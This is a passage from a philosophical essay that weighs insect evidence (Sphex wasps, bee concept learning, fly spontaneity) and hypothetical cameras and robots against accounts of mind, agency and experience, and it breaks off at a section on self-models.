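Female digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* paralyse crickets and store them in a burrow as food for their young. A wasp that brings a cricket home leaves it at the entrance, goes down alone, comes back up and drags it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was underground, she fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

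Most philosophers know the story from a 1963 book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, who compared the wasp's routine to computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to describe a worry about free will, which is that people might be sphexish too, in ways that are harder to notice.

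Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to its source and found that Fabre's own results were mixed. In a second colony of the same species, after Fabre had moved the cricket two or three times, the first wasp seized it by its antennae and dragged it straight down. Her neighbours eventually did the same. Wasps in a third place kept repeating the routine. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its behaviour, decided that the wasps that kept repeating it were the normal ones. He also reports in *More Hunting Wasps* that a wasp of another genus, *Tachytes*, kept going down alone however often he moved her prey.

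The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated Fabre's experiment on a single *Sphex* of another species. She took her grasshopper straight in after they had moved it five times, and after four moves the next day. On the last day she went back down alone seven times before dragging it in. A popular biology book of 1931 described both Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph. Wooldridge listed that book among his references, and Keijzer thinks he took the story from it. Wooldridge's version leaves out the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name, which made the story hard for readers to check.

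Later studies also gave mixed results. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends could make a related wasp repeat the visit up to twenty times before she stopped. Walter Teschner reported in 1959 that another species stopped after three or four times. The largest test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions, one after another. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

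The visit also has uses that the story leaves out. Some of Teschner's wasps turned round inside the burrow so that they could come out head first and grab the caterpillar. A wasp that skipped the visit had to find another way to turn. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to prey getting stuck in the tunnel.

Keijzer is right that the retellings turned a mixed result into a law about insects. But the same figures give little support to the opposite view, that the wasps understood the problem. If each wasp had a 4 per cent chance of skipping the visit at random on any trial, about 46 per cent would break out over fifteen trials, since 1 − 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. Of the 22 wasps in Brockmann's test that either broke out or repeated the visit every time, ten (45 per cent) broke out. The Peckhams' wasp did no better on her last day than on her first, so she had apparently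 not learned much.

An automatic camera can get stuck in a similar way. If it faces a blank wall, it may move its lens back and forth, searching for an edge to focus on. Its designers can make it stop after five attempts, but nobody would conclude from this that it has a mind. Escaping from a loop is therefore weak evidence of a mind. Getting stuck in one is also weak evidence against a mind, since people too repeat actions that have stopped working.

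### What bees can learn

Bees provide better evidence of flexibility, because experimenters have trained them on tasks that wild bees never face. Giurfa, Zhang and Jenett (2001), in *The concepts of ‘sameness’ and ‘difference’ in an insect*, trained small groups of honeybees in a maze. Lee explains in *same difference* that the maze was Y-shaped and that a bee met a sample at the entrance before choosing between two arms. If the sample was blue, for example, the sugar water was in the blue arm, not the yellow one. The sample changed between visits, so always choosing blue did not work.

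The bees learned this, but they could have simply memorised two rules, "blue after blue" and "yellow after yellow". The experimenters therefore replaced the colours with striped patterns new to the bees, and gave no sugar during these tests. The bees chose the matching pattern roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Bees that had learned the rule with odours also applied it to colours, and other groups learned to choose whichever arm differed from the sample. Giurfa notes in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (2021) that an animal has to encode a relation like sameness independently of the physical features of the things being compared, which is why nobody expected to find this ability in an insect.

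The mechanism may be simple. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, modelled parts of the honeybee brain and found that the model could learn both sameness and difference. The model relies on cells that respond less strongly when a stimulus is soon repeated. Suppose a new colour makes 100 cells fire, but only 60 fire when the same colour returns a few seconds later. A bee could learn to choose the match by approaching when fewer than 80 cells fire, or the odd one out by approaching when more than 80 fire. The rule works for stripes as well as colours because it depends only on the amount of activity. However, this mechanism detects whether the bee has just seen something, and would not by itself let it judge whether two objects side by side are alike.

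In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka tested about forty bumblebees with small cubes and spheres. One shape held sugar water and the other bitter quinine. Some bees learned the difference in the light, where a transparent cover stopped them touching the objects, and then chose by touch in the dark. Others learned by touch in the dark and then chose by sight. Both groups spent more time on the shape that had held sugar, although they had never used that sense to tell these objects apart.

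A bee might recognise an object across two senses by storing its shape in a form that both can use. More modestly, it may store only one feature, such as sharp edges. The bees had grown up with both senses, and could have learned long before the experiment that things that look sharp-edged also feel sharp-edged. In Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, Solvi warned that the result does not mean bees experience the world as people do.

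In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to expect sugar when a small ball was at the centre of a platform. The bees then had to move a ball there themselves to get the sugar. Ten bees first watched another bee do it, ten saw the ball pulled into place by a hidden magnet, and ten had no demonstration. The bees that had watched another bee succeeded on almost every trial, the magnet group on roughly three-quarters, and the rest on about a third. The demonstrator always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When all three could move, the observers usually chose the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the ball in the demonstration.

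So the observers were not simply copying, but they may not have worked out that a shorter route would save effort. They already associated a ball at the centre with sugar, and the demonstration may have made them more interested in moving balls. A bee that tugs at the first ball it reaches will often tug at the nearest one. As the ball gets closer to the centre, the scene looks more like the one that came with sugar, which could encourage the bee to keep tugging.

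In all three experiments, even the simple explanation involves the bees learning something new and applying it in a situation they had not met before. This refutes the claim that insects only run fixed routines, but it does not show that the bees have concepts as people do or think about what they are doing.

### Beliefs and desires in a bee

In *On Being Simple Minded*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that ants and bees have beliefs and desires. He repeats the *Sphex* story in its usual form, and accepts that insects would have no minds if all their behaviour were that rigid. He also gives a stronger example of rigidity. An Australian digger wasp builds a tower with a bell-shaped top over her burrow, which keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. If someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds another tower and bell on top of the hole instead of patching it.

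Carruthers does not think varied behaviour is enough for a mind either. A male cricket may sing to attract females or wait silently near a singer to intercept them, and a silent male may start singing if the singers around him disappear. An inherited programme with a conditional rule could produce this behaviour. He thinks a mind needs separate belief states and desire states. These states are made of parts, and they combine to guide action because of what those parts represent. It is not enough that we can describe something as if it had beliefs, since we can describe a thermostat that way.

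In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers describes a bee that has found nectar 200 metres from the hive, in a direction 30 degrees west of the sun. If the bee is at the hive and wants nectar, it should fly 200 metres at 30 degrees. If it is at the nectar and wants to go home, it should add 180 degrees and fly 200 metres at 210. The same record of the nectar's location leads to different flights depending on where the bee is and what it wants. Desert ants also keep track of their distance and direction from home, and Carruthers expects the conclusion to hold for all insects that navigate.

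Carruthers argues that if the bee had a separate routine for each task, it would need at least five, for tasks such as scouting, returning home and following a dance, and each would repeat the same calculations of distance and direction. He thinks this duplication is very unlikely because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. But the routines could all draw on a single record, with hunger or a full stomach switching between them. Carruthers could reasonably call the record a belief and the state of the switch a desire, but the words would then mean much less than they usually do.

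Carruthers cites a case that is harder for his opponents to explain, the biologist Thomas Seeley's observations of bees whose feeding site had run dry the evening before. The next morning a few bees checked the site, while most waited in the hive and watched other bees dance. The waiting bees ignored dances for other places and set off only when a dance indicated their old site. Carruthers infers that a waiting bee represents that there *was* nectar at the site, and updates this when it sees the dance. A simpler possibility is that the bee stores a route, and a matching dance or a familiar scent reactivates it. The bee would then need to remember the place, but not to represent the nectar as having been there in the past.

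Carruthers's evidence for planning comes from jumping spiders, which are not insects. In one experiment, spiders looked from the top of a pole at prey they could reach from either of two other poles. When one route had a gap, the spiders usually took the other, even though they first had to climb down and walk to the base of its pole. Before they left, they traced the routes backwards from the prey with their eyes, and looked back at the prey when they found a gap. This is good evidence that the spiders chose a route in advance, but it is not evidence about bees.

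The main philosophical objection concerns how freely an animal can recombine its thoughts. Under the philosopher Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, someone who can think that the cup is red and the ball is blue must also be able to think that the cup is blue and the ball is red. Otherwise, they do not have separate concepts of the cup, the ball and the colours. A bee represents where nectar and possible nest sites lie relative to the hive, but it probably never represents where one possible nest site lies relative to another.

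Carruthers answers that a bee may never form such a thought because it has no use for it. People also have countless thoughts available that they never think. He adds in *Invertebrate Minds* that people can combine any of their concepts because they can suppose things at will, as children do in pretend play, and that this ability probably evolved in creatures that already had minds. He therefore argues that each part of a thought need only be replaceable by some of the animal's other concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011) disagrees in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, arguing that bees fail both the Generality Constraint and the requirements for having definite concepts at all. In a separate chapter, *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, Carruthers argues that some versions of Evans's constraint have no good motivation and that the others support his view.

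The weaker demand seems fair, since meeting it is enough to show that a state has working parts. But neither version helps distinguish a bee from a machine. The robot camera could store the distance and direction of each object around it and calculate the position of any object relative to any other, so it would meet Evans's full constraint more easily than a bee does.

### Open-ended learning

Carruthers keeps belief and desire separate from experience, and refers readers to an earlier book for his argument that bees do not have experience. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect learning and experience much more closely. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they propose that a form of open-ended learning called unlimited associative learning marks the evolutionary transition to animals with experience. An animal with this capacity can learn the value of a new combination of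 stimuli or actions and then build on what it has learned, so the number of things it could learn is practically endless. A sea slug that learns to withdraw its gill when a touch predicts a shock has a much more limited capacity.

Most of the honeybee evidence comes from experiments on harnessed bees. A bee sticks out its tongue when sugar touches its antennae, and soon does the same for an odour that regularly comes before the sugar.

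| What the animal must be able to do | Example | Evidence in honeybees |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about a combination as distinct from its parts | Lemon or mint alone brings sugar, but both together do not | Yes |
| Learn about stimuli with no inborn meaning | A striped pattern in a maze leads to sugar | Yes |
| Connect events across a gap in time | An odour ends some seconds before the sugar arrives | Yes |
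| Build one association on another | Lemon predicts sugar, then mint predicts lemon | Yes |
| Change a value it has learned | Lemon stops bringing sugar and mint starts | Yes |

The last result is weaker than it may look, because the bee gets new experience of both odours. Carruthers describes a harder test that Anthony Dickinson and colleagues gave to rats. The rats learned to get different foods by different actions, and one food later made them ill. Once they had tried that food again and found they disliked it, they stopped performing the action that used to produce it, even though illness had never followed that action. Fruit flies have also passed several of the tests in the table, though the evidence that they learn about combinations is more mixed. Nobody has tried the whole set on most insects.

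Ginsburg and Jablonka begin with capacities that many researchers associate with experience, including attention, combining many features into one percept, keeping information available over time, assigning value, and distinguishing one's own body from the world. They then argue that open-ended learning requires all of these capacities to work together. An animal that can learn this way would therefore have them all, and probably experience too.

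Either step could fail. The features might occur together without experience, a possibility Nagel raised with his robots. Or an animal might pass the learning tests without having all the features. Cope and colleagues' model is a reason to take this second possibility seriously, because it can learn sameness and difference with much simpler machinery than many people had thought necessary.

Research on people gives the proposal some support. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone that predicted a puff of air to the eye. When there was a gap between the tone and the puff, only the people who noticed that the tone predicted the puff learned to blink in time. When the tone lasted until the puff, people could learn without noticing this. This suggests that learning across a gap has some connection with awareness. But awareness here meant knowing how the tone and the puff were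 related, and the people who failed to learn presumably heard the tone too.

### The camera that learns

The tracking camera is also flexible, since it learned from examples and can recognise dogs that weren't among them. Dretske's point that learning can give a state a function of its own therefore doesn't exclude the camera. Many bees learn throughout their lives, whereas many cameras stop learning when they leave the factory, but an engineer could remove this difference by letting the camera continue to learn.

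The more important difference, as with perception, is that nothing goes better or worse for the tracking camera. Open-ended learning requires a system to treat some things as worth approaching and others as worth avoiding, and to change its behaviour when their value changes. The tracking camera does not do this, so the bee is more flexible in this respect.

With enough training, the robot camera could probably pass all five tests. Engineers already use learning methods in which a program receives a numerical reward and gradually assigns value to whatever predicts it. If a charger has value and a green door usually leads to the charger, the door acquires value too, and so does a corridor that leads to the door. This is close to the fourth row of the table. The program can also learn about combinations, link events separated by a delay and revise the values it has assigned.

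Ginsburg and Jablonka offered their marker for living animals and do not claim that any machine that passes the tests has experience. There is a reason for this restriction, though it could look like adding "and is alive" just to keep robots out. A marker is useful only where it usually accompanies the thing it indicates. A temperature of 39 degrees suggests illness in a person but not in a stone that has been lying in the sun. If evolution produced open-ended learning only by producing the whole set of features, the learning is evidence of those features in a bee, but an engineer may have produced the same learning in a robot by another route. Even so, the difference between the bee and the robot would lie in how each of them learns, and finding it would require looking inside both.

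### Instincts that people feel

Even if the argument from instinct had been right that every insect runs fixed routines, it would not follow that insects feel nothing. Carruthers points out that people have fixed routines too, such as sneezing, coughing, and the mouth and tongue movements that go with disgust. He uses these to show that a creature with a mind can also have rigid instincts. They also show that an instinctive response can involve feeling, since nobody has to learn how to be disgusted, yet disgust feels like something, as do hunger and the urge to sneeze.

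Flexible behaviour can also occur without the experience we would expect, as in blindsight. Flexibility and experience can therefore each occur without the other, at least for particular pieces of behaviour.

Someone could still argue that feelings are useful mainly to animals that can choose. Disgust helps a person avoid the same food next week, but the movements that expel the food could probably work without any feeling. If that is why feelings evolved, a completely rigid animal would have had little use for them, and rigidity would be some evidence against experience. Carruthers similarly claims that an animal that withdraws from damage only by reflex should not count as feeling pain in the sense that matters morally, because it does not want the pain to stop. These arguments support taking flexible learning seriously as a marker of experience, but they give little reason to deny experience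 to bees, whose behaviour is not rigid in this way.

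## Does it act for goals of its own?

Things can go better or worse for a bee, but apparently not for the tracking camera. One could therefore distinguish them by agency, a system's capacity to act for its own goals. Philosophers disagree about what makes a goal a system's own, and on the least demanding account even an automatic camera has goals.

### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose in a way that applies to both animals and machines. It calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation to something else. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands have no final position to reach. A torpedo that steers towards its target does behave purposefully. It uses negative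 feedback, meaning that its remaining distance from the goal controls its next movement, which reduces that distance.

Autofocus works the same way. One common kind compares light that has passed through opposite sides of the lens to find the size and direction of the focusing error. Suppose that on each cycle the motor moves the lens toward sharp focus by the error multiplied by a fixed number, the gain. The new error is then (1 − gain) times the old one.

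| Gain | Error at start | After one cycle | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |

With a gain of 0.5 the lens approaches the right position steadily, and with 1.5 it overshoots but still settles. With 2.5 it swings further out each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. With a suitable gain, the lens follows when the person in the picture steps forward, because the error changes.

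On Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's account, the bare sensor has no purposes because it does nothing with its signals, but the automatic camera does have them. The tracking camera may also do what they called first-order prediction, if it aims its mount at where a running dog is about to be. Their example was a cat that runs to where the mouse is going. Insects clearly have purposes on this account too, as when a bee corrects its course to stay in the middle of a tunnel.

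In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to such accounts on the grounds that the goal may not exist. If someone has removed a dish of sugar water, a bee may still fly to where it was, and no signal from the dish can be guiding the bee. We would have to say that something in the bee stands for the dish. This is a good objection, but it doesn't exclude machines in general, because the robot camera could also drive to a charger that someone has taken away.

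A more serious problem is that the camera's goal seems to be somebody else's. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the torpedo as intrinsically purposeful because its target controls its course, whereas a gun works the same way wherever it is pointed. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) uses "intrinsic" for a purpose that comes from the thing itself. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from the knife's maker or user. The autofocus loop is intrinsically purposeful in Rosenblueth's 1943 sense but not in Nahas's. If an engineer reprogrammed it to seek the blurriest image, it would do so just as reliably, and the camera would be no worse off. Nahas concludes that feedback can't explain agency, because a goal must belong to an agent. This seems right, but we still need a way to tell which things are agents.

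### Acts of the whole animal

Burge, whose account of perception relied on constancy, thinks that what he calls primitive agency appeared before perception. On his account, an organism acts, roughly, when its behaviour is coordinated, serves a function and comes from the central behavioural capacities of the whole individual. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, acts when it swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, but not when it digests something or is carried along by a current. It can act without any representation of where it is going.

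This fits the ordinary judgement that flying to a flower is something a bee does in a way that digesting is not. "Central" is harder to define. In a bee we would look to the brain, but a paramecium has none, and its nucleus is not a substitute. When the cell bumps into something, calcium enters through its outer membrane and reverses the beating of its cilia, with no direct involvement from the nucleus.

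Some of what an insect does, including some of its learning, may come from only part of the insect, and that part need not include the brain. Adrian Horridge reported in 1962 that headless cockroaches could learn to keep a leg raised if lowering it brought an electric shock. The nerve clusters in the body were enough for this learning.

*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) offers a similar idea that does not require a single centre. On this view, behaviour is goal-directed when larger structures influence the smaller ones nested inside them. A dung beetle, for example, takes its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. Individual legs may slip or meet a stone, but the beetle as a whole keeps moving away.

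The automatic camera does badly on a test of whole-system control, because its focusing and exposure loops can each run without the other, like reflexes. The tracking camera is a borderline case. The robot camera would pass, because its program chooses between exploring and recharging and then coordinates the wheels, the mount and the model of its body. Burge had organisms in mind, whose behaviour has biological functions. Requiring such functions would exclude the robot camera even though it has whole-system control.

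### Three conditions for an agent

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed that an agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate this activity by norms. They thought that earlier definitions, by using terms such as "goals" or "action", already assumed most of what they should explain.

They illustrate individuality with a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp, which form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are bolted together, but people still decide where it ends, for example whether a robot camera includes its charger. A living cell, by contrast, makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people grant an artefact its identity, whereas an organism has an identity of its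 own. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

Being an active source is hard to define. One suggestion is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. Rosenblueth and colleagues classified soaring flight as passive because a gliding bird uses very little of its own energy. Barandiaran and colleagues think this overlooks how the bird uses small wing movements to make the wind carry it where it is going. Another suggestion is to check whether changes inside the system regularly come before changes outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that this is enough, partly because the usual statistical methods assume that the system is fairly stable and close to linear. It is also not enough for a movement to start inside the body, since the tremor of Parkinson's disease does so but is hardly something the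 person does.

On one definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that adapts its exchanges with its surroundings and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Even simple models of the first cells can meet this definition. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the definition's three conditions refers to being alive, so a machine could in principle meet them.

### Flies in an empty drum

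Experiments can at least test whether insects start actions without an outside signal. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued female fruit flies to small hooks and held each one at the centre of a drum about 6 centimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't go anywhere. A meter measured how hard it tried to turn left or right, 20 times a second for half an hour.

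Thirteen flies faced a blank white drum that stayed still whatever they did. Another 13 could rotate a drum with one black stripe by trying to turn, and 13 more could rotate an evenly patterned drum the same way. Even the flies in the blank drum, whose view never changed, kept producing short bursts of turning, which correspond to the sudden turns that flies make in free flight.

The researchers tested whether these bursts were random noise. If a fly had the same chance of turning at every moment, and turned once a second on average, only about one gap in 150 would last more than 5 seconds, and one in 22,000 more than 10. The real flies had more long gaps than this. Their timing also deviated further from perfect randomness than that of 13 simulated series (H = 17.2, p < 0.0007 across all four groups). Differences this large would rarely arise by chance.

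Perhaps the chance of turning itself drifts at random, for instance because the fly gets more or less excited. Maye and colleagues simulated this too, and the simulation also produced many long gaps between turns. They then shuffled the order of the gaps. Shuffling the flies' gaps usually changed a measure of the series' structure, but shuffling the simulation's gaps made no clear difference. So the length of a fly's gap depended partly on the gaps before it.

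In a further test, the researchers used part of each recording to predict the rest. Nonlinear models did better than linear ones, as one would expect if a deterministic process in the brain magnifies small differences. A simple example is to take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. After eight rounds, a starting value of 0.300 gives about 0.45, while 0.301 gives about 0.72. The process involves no chance, but someone who knew the starting number only roughly could not predict the outcome. Maye and colleagues conclude that the fly's brain contains an "initiator" of behaviour and that even flies have genuine spontaneity.

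A random number generator that gave the fly a constant chance of turning would not do as well, because the gaps between turns would have the wrong lengths and no order. The researchers also tried a program with three connected nonlinear generators. They could adjust its output to look like a fly's or to have the nonlinear pattern, but not both at once. But this was only one program. The rule in the last paragraph takes one line of code, and an engineer could use something like it to make the tracking camera swing about in an empty room without anybody thinking that the camera had acquired goals.

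The statistics therefore support the claim that flies do not simply wait for stimuli, but not that they act for reasons of their own. The evidence is also limited, because each group was small, predictions of the gaps were weak (those of the raw turning signal were much better), and a fly on a hook still receives sensations from its own body. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* also reports low randomness in these flies, but it reanalysed the same recordings, so it supports the original calculations without adding any new flies.

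Research on other insects suggests what the turns might be for. In *Evidence for a pervasive ‘idling-mode’ activity template in flying and pedestrian insects*, Reynolds, Jones and colleagues (2015) looked for a similar pattern of bursts in honeybees and several moth species, because they expected all such animals to share it. In *Free-Flight Odor Tracking in Drosophila Is Consistent with an Optimal Intermittent Scale-Free*, fruit flies in an arena one metre wide flew in straight lines broken by rapid turns of about 90 degrees, and the distance between turns had no typical value. Many short flights with an occasional long one can be an efficient way to search for scattered food. Unpredictable turns can also help a female housefly escape a male, who copies her turns only about 30 milliseconds later.

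If that is right, spontaneous turning is useful to the fly because it needs food and has things to avoid. The camera's swings could be useful to the camera only if something counted as success for it.

### Acting to stay in existence

Jonas thought that metabolism explains why things matter to an organism. An organism has to keep replacing its own material or it stops existing, whereas a machine with feedback exists whether it is running or switched off. A camera can lie in a drawer for ten years and still be the same camera, but a bee would soon starve there.

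In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as networks of processes that produce the parts, including the boundary, that keep the network going. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Drawing on Jonas, Andreas Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that such a system has purposes of its own, and the philosopher Evan Thompson has developed the idea further. Sugar, for example, is food only because a cell needs it, and that need comes from how the cell maintains itself, so no designer has to supply the goal.

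Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that this account was incomplete. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so self-production cannot explain how things can go badly for a cell that is still alive. He added that the system must be able to detect when it is approaching the limits of its survival and act to avoid them. A bee that goes to find more sugar when it is running out meets this requirement.

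Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a problematic ambiguity in how these writers define value and norms. Honeybees illustrate one difficulty. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting tears out of her body. If her only norm is to survive, stinging is a mistake, yet it is one of the things workers do well. We could say that the norm belongs to the colony, but then the bee's goals are no longer entirely her own. Nahas proposes instead that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many activities that fit together over its life cycle. This accommodates the sting, but it is vaguer and would be harder to apply to a machine.

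The robot camera is the best test of these ideas. Robots that recharge themselves date back to the late 1940s, when the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" that returned to a lighted hutch when their batteries ran low. Such a robot detects that it is approaching a limit, acts to avoid it, and stops working if it fails, which is very close to what Di Paolo asked for.

Jonas would reply that a robot with a flat battery still exists, and its owner can recharge it next year. But some insects can stop and restart too. The larva of an African midge, *Polypedilum vanderplanki*, can dry out almost completely, with no detectable metabolism, and then revive in water, reportedly after 17 years in one case. If a system that can stop without being destroyed has no goals of its own, then this larva has none either.

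A better reason for treating the robot differently from the midge larva is that the larva uses its energy to build and repair the body it feeds with. The robot's electricity turns its wheels and runs its program, but does not build or repair its parts. In the 2000s, engineers in Bristol built a robot called EcoBot II that could run on dead flies, but bacteria inside its fuel cells did the digesting, and nothing from the flies became part of the robot's structure.

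The recharging robot therefore has a goal of its own in a limited sense. If it fails to reach the charger, it stops working, whereas a camera that fails to focus carries on as before. But recharging does not produce the robot's body the way feeding produces a bee's. A machine that made its own replacement parts would be much harder to classify, and Barandiaran and colleagues would have no reason to reject it as an agent just because people had built the first one.

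### Bacteria have goals too

Accounts based on self-maintenance separate the bee from present cameras, but they put it in the same group as bacteria. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in short straight runs and then tumbles, which points it in a new direction at random. As it swims, it compares the concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration of an attractive chemical has risen, it delays the next tumble. The bacterium never chooses a direction, but its runs towards food last longer than its runs away from it, so it gradually moves towards the food.

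The bacterium maintains itself, moves under its own power and can fail to get what it needs. It can even do something like making a mistake. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals because they fit its receptors, even though it cannot use them as food.

Plants also act for goals of their own. Florka (*Do Plants Have Cognition?*, 2025) accepts that plants have a basic kind of agency, which all living things share, but sees no good reason to think that plants feel anything. Linson and Calvo (*Zoocentrism in the weeds?*, 2020) go further and argue that plants meet any general standard of cognition that is not written for animals. Even if they are right, cognition in their sense is not the same as experience.

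The main objection to using agency of this kind as a marker of experience is that bacteria and daffodils have goals of their own too. Someone could accept that they have experience, but most people would find this much harder to believe than that bees do. If we deny that bacteria and daffodils have experience, a bee's goals give us little reason to think that it does, because so many things with goals of their own apparently feel nothing.

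In 2017 the philosopher Fermín Fulda argued that bacteria are agents, but neither thinkers nor machines, the two categories people tend to put them in. A bacterium responds to opportunities and obstacles in ways that suit its goals, but it does not need to represent those goals or think about them. This seems a sensible description of *E. coli*. It also means that we cannot infer a mind from agency, so anyone who argues that bees have minds has to point to something bacteria lack, such as perception or open-ended learning.

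The usual reply is that metabolism is necessary for experience but not sufficient. This would exclude the robot camera without including every bacterium. But we still need a reason to think metabolism is necessary. Every creature we are confident has experience is alive, but each also has carbon-based cells and ancestors, so we can't tell from these cases which features matter.

An organism can also need something without feeling the need. A pilot at high altitude can run dangerously short of oxygen without feeling breathless, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. Conversely, people care intensely about chess problems, which have nothing to do with staying alive. Self-maintenance may still explain why feelings evolved.

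### Measuring the difference

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to avoid arguments about life by looking at how a system changes the information it receives. They propose three classes. In the first, the output is

R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + ε(t)

where I is the input at time t, α is a gain that does not depend on the input, and ε is noise. Anyone who knows the gain can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. A Class II system transforms its input in a way that nobody can simply reverse, but by a fixed rule, and it may store past inputs. In a Class III system, what the system has done before also changes the rule itself.

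They claim that Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The bare sensor fits Class I well. A feedback loop like autofocus belongs in Class II, and so does the tracking camera if it stopped learning at the factory. A bee belongs in Class III because it learns. So do a tracking camera that keeps learning and the robot camera, if it changes its own rules with experience.

The scheme usefully applies the same test to cells and machines, but its boundaries are not yet clear. Kagan and colleagues place a classical on/off thermostat in Class I, although nobody can recover the exact temperature from knowing that the heating is on. They also place "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for switching fully on or off. Even with better boundaries, the test would only rule systems out. It would exclude most simple cameras, but a camera that keeps learning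 would be in the same class as the bee.

### Does experience need a living body?

In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that experience depends on our nature as living organisms. He starts from the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from the heart and gut, and uses the predictions to keep the body alive. On his view, emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. He also argues that a brain's activity can't be separated from its cells as cleanly as a computer's program can be separated from its hardware, since brain cells change as they signal and also have to keep themselves alive.

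Seth does not claim that all living things have experience, so bacteria are not a counterexample. He also does not rule out artificial experience, which he thinks becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. The bee has a brain that helps to regulate its body. The robot camera monitors its battery, but Seth would consider this very different from what living cells do.

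In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) puts less weight on metabolism and allows that an artificial system might have experience without being alive. He suggests that experience depends on how nervous systems combine signals that pass between particular cells with electrical rhythms that spread across large groups of them.

Some of his evidence comes from flies. Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles per second. This activity changed when the researchers linked the shape to a reward, and was much weaker in a sleep-like state. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues later showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates, so that they could tell from brain recordings which one a fly was attending to. Flies usually preferred the large one. After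 the researchers paired the small one with activation of a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more, and its flicker became locked in time to the faster brain rhythm.

These experiments connect the rhythms with attention, which may not be the same as experience. Some people with blindsight can attend to places where they report seeing nothing. Still, if Godfrey-Smith is right, a fly has something the robot camera lacks, and new software would not supply it. A program that calculates a brain rhythm stores numbers that describe the wave, but the chip does not produce the wave.

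Functionalists have a well-known argument against views like this. Suppose surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same jobs, and the person goes on behaving as usual. It would be very strange if experience faded while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed, so the material seems not to matter.

Godfrey-Smith replies that no chip would do exactly the same job as a neuron. It would fire a millisecond early or late and change slightly differently with use, and these small differences would build up as the surgeons replaced more neurons. Chalmers, who developed the replacement argument in detail, points out that brains are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within the range of the noise. Godfrey-Smith answers that the noise and the constant changes in neurons are part of how brains work, and that small errors in reproducing them would still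 add up.

Seth is right that the argument relies on an unrealistically perfect replacement. But a fever also changes the timing of nerve signals, and people with fevers still have experiences, so some differences in timing do not matter. Both sides need to say which ones do. If brain rhythms matter because of what they do for attention, a functionalist can add them to the list of functions that a machine would need. Seth would object that simulating a storm does not make anything wet. The functionalist can answer that simulating a calculation produces a real answer. They disagree about whether experience is more like a storm or a calculation. This dispute matters less for the bee than for the robot camera, because the bee already has a living body and electrical rhythms, and a functionalist would not count either against it.

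## Does it have a model of itself?

Seth's theory emphasises a brain's predictions about its own body. Other writers also think that experience depends on how a creature relates to itself, which they usually call self-awareness. The word covers several capacities, and an animal could have one without the rest. It might distinguish changes it has caused from changes in the world, take account of its own size and shape, recognise itself, or judge how much it knows. Each involves a self-model in the broad sense of an internal state that represents something about the system and guides what it does.

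### How a fly manages to turn

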